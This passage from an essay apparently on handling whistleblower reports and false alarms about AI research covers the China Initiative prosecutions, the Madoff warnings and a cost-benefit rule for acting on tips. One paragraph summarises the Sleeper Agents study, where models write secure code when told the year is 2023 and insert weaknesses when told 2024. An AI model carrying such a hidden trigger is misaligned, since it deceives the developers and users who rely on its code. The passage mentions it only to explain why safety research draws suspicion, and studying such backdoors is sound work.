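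Beri and Baker recommend rewards of a similar size for AI, along with enough staff to sort through the tips. A percentage of the fine may be worth little under current AI law. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, far less than Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing at OpenAI. A fixed minimum payment would be a better incentive, but it would also make a lucky guess more profitable.

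### Scientists under suspicion

False alarms can ruin careers, as happened to some scientists during the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. Most of the academics it prosecuted were charged with hiding Chinese funding or jobs, and several of the best-known cases collapsed.

Federal agents arrested Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, in February 2020. Hu spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job. His trial ended in a hung jury, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021. The university later offered him his job back. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, after officials at the agency funding his research said he had not been required to disclose the Chinese ties in question.

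Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, waited even longer to be cleared, almost five years from his arrest. A jury convicted him in 2022, but the trial judge threw out most of the convictions and an appeals court overturned the last one in July 2024. Other prosecutions succeeded. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of tax offences and of lying about his links to China, though prosecutors did not accuse him of spying.

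The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022 and acknowledged that the programme had created a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. By then the programme had frightened many scientists who faced no charges. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between late 2021 and early 2022 and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

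Links with China were a poor guide to espionage because they were common and usually legal, and American universities had encouraged many of them. An investigator who starts with such links will mostly find innocent people. Any unreported grant or error on a form can then seem to confirm the original suspicion.

Excluding a whole institution has similar problems. If it runs 1,000 of the field's 10,000 projects, including 5 of the 10 harmful ones, a ban will also affect 995 harmless projects. The harmful projects may also continue without publishing, which would make them harder to monitor.

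Conferences and publishers may impose bans because they fear breaking the law, even when they don't suspect any particular author. In May 2019 the IEEE, a professional society that publishes a great deal of AI research, barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from peer review because of US trade restrictions, though nobody had accused them of misusing a manuscript. It lifted the ban within days, after researchers protested and the US Commerce Department clarified the rules.

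### Research that only looks dangerous

Safety researchers are especially likely to attract false alarms, because they often have to create the behaviour they want to prevent. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to behave deceptively. The models wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. The team then found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Someone who read only about the first step could reasonably suspect the researchers of building a tool for sabotage.

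A search for words such as "deception", "jailbreak" or "bioweapon" will flag many safety papers, because safety researchers describe the danger openly. People planning harm have reason to avoid such words. If each flag delays a paper by months, researchers may choose topics less likely to be flagged, and the field will learn less about the dangers it is trying to prevent.

A reviewer can't exempt every project with "safety" in the title, because a harmful project could use the same label. The reviewer can learn more by asking how the team handled the danger, including whether the experiment needed a working harmful model, who can download it, and whether the team warned developers about any weakness it found. The answers also help the reviewer spot honest but careless projects, such as a safety team's plan to publish a dangerous model's parameters without restriction.

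### The cost of silence

Ignoring a true alarm can do just as much harm. One of the few outsiders in Beri and Baker's sample is Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who repeatedly warned the SEC, starting in 2000, that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. The SEC investigated Madoff but did not uncover the fraud, which continued until he confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business and never investigated them competently. A count of the SEC's false alarms made in early 2008 might have wrongly included Markopolos's warnings.

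Delay matters because most wrongdoing continues until someone stops it. In 80% of Beri and Baker's cases, it was ongoing rather than a single event. Where they could establish when it ended, it had typically lasted about three years, though two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, so much of the delay probably came before the whistleblowers found out, or after they reported it to someone who did nothing.

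The costs of acting and of staying silent can be compared directly. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, *S* the harm from ignoring a true alarm and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is better than ignoring the alarm when:

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

With 8 true alarms and 200 false ones, *S* has to be more than 25 times *F*. Reading a paper confidentially easily passes this test because it takes a few hours and harms nobody, but publicly accusing a scientist usually fails it.

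The formula compares accusing someone only with doing nothing, so it seems to justify a public accusation on very weak evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic, because a thousand deaths are far worse than 25 ruined careers. If a quiet check would settle the matter in a week, and a week's delay would add little danger, checking first prevents nearly as much harm and ruins far fewer careers. The case for skipping the check is strong only when the danger is immediate, and even then it may be possible to block a download or pause an experiment without naming anyone.

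### How to sort reports

The first check should be quick, cheap and confidential. The first reader only has to decide whether a report is specific enough to check and whether it would matter if true. One person spending two hours on each of the 208 flagged projects could read them all in about ten working weeks. Full investigations took the Australian companies 49 days on average, so at that rate investigating all 208 one after another would take about 28 years.

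A different person should make the second check, preferably with different evidence. If the first person has read the paper, the second might examine the code or ask how the team obtained its data. One way to limit shared prejudice is to hide the researchers' names and nationalities at first, and reveal their funders and employers only after the reader has written down an opinion of the work. Knowing who paid for the work can then inform the final decision without influencing the earlier judgements.

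The accused researchers should have a chance to reply before anyone decides against them. They may clear up a mistake in minutes by producing a consent form or explaining a technical term. But a warning gives a guilty team time to delete files or look for the person who reported it, so investigators should first secure the evidence and remove details that could identify the reporter. They should also set a deadline for the reply, so that the accused can't block the process by staying silent. KAIST, for instance, answered its critics only after the boycott had begun.

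A public accusation should normally be the last step, and include only what investigators have verified. "This paper uses a withdrawn dataset" is easier to prove than "these researchers are helping the secret police", and may be enough to get the paper corrected. More serious penalties need more agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement under an AI agreement, which would make it harder for one government to punish a rival on a pretext. If a public accusation turns out to be wrong, the correction should be at least as prominent.

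There have to be exceptions when officials refuse to act or are involved in the wrongdoing. If Peter Buxtun had kept waiting for his managers, the Tuskegee study would have lasted longer. A whistleblower who goes to the press in such a case can still let a journalist verify the evidence before publication.

Investigators should also keep a confidential record of reports they could not prove. In the earlier example, a single alarm had less than a 4% chance of being right, but a second independent one raised that to 62%. If the first report is no longer on file when the second arrives, nobody will notice the connection. Employers or governments could use such a file as a blacklist, so few people should have access to it, and investigators should delete reports they have shown to be false.
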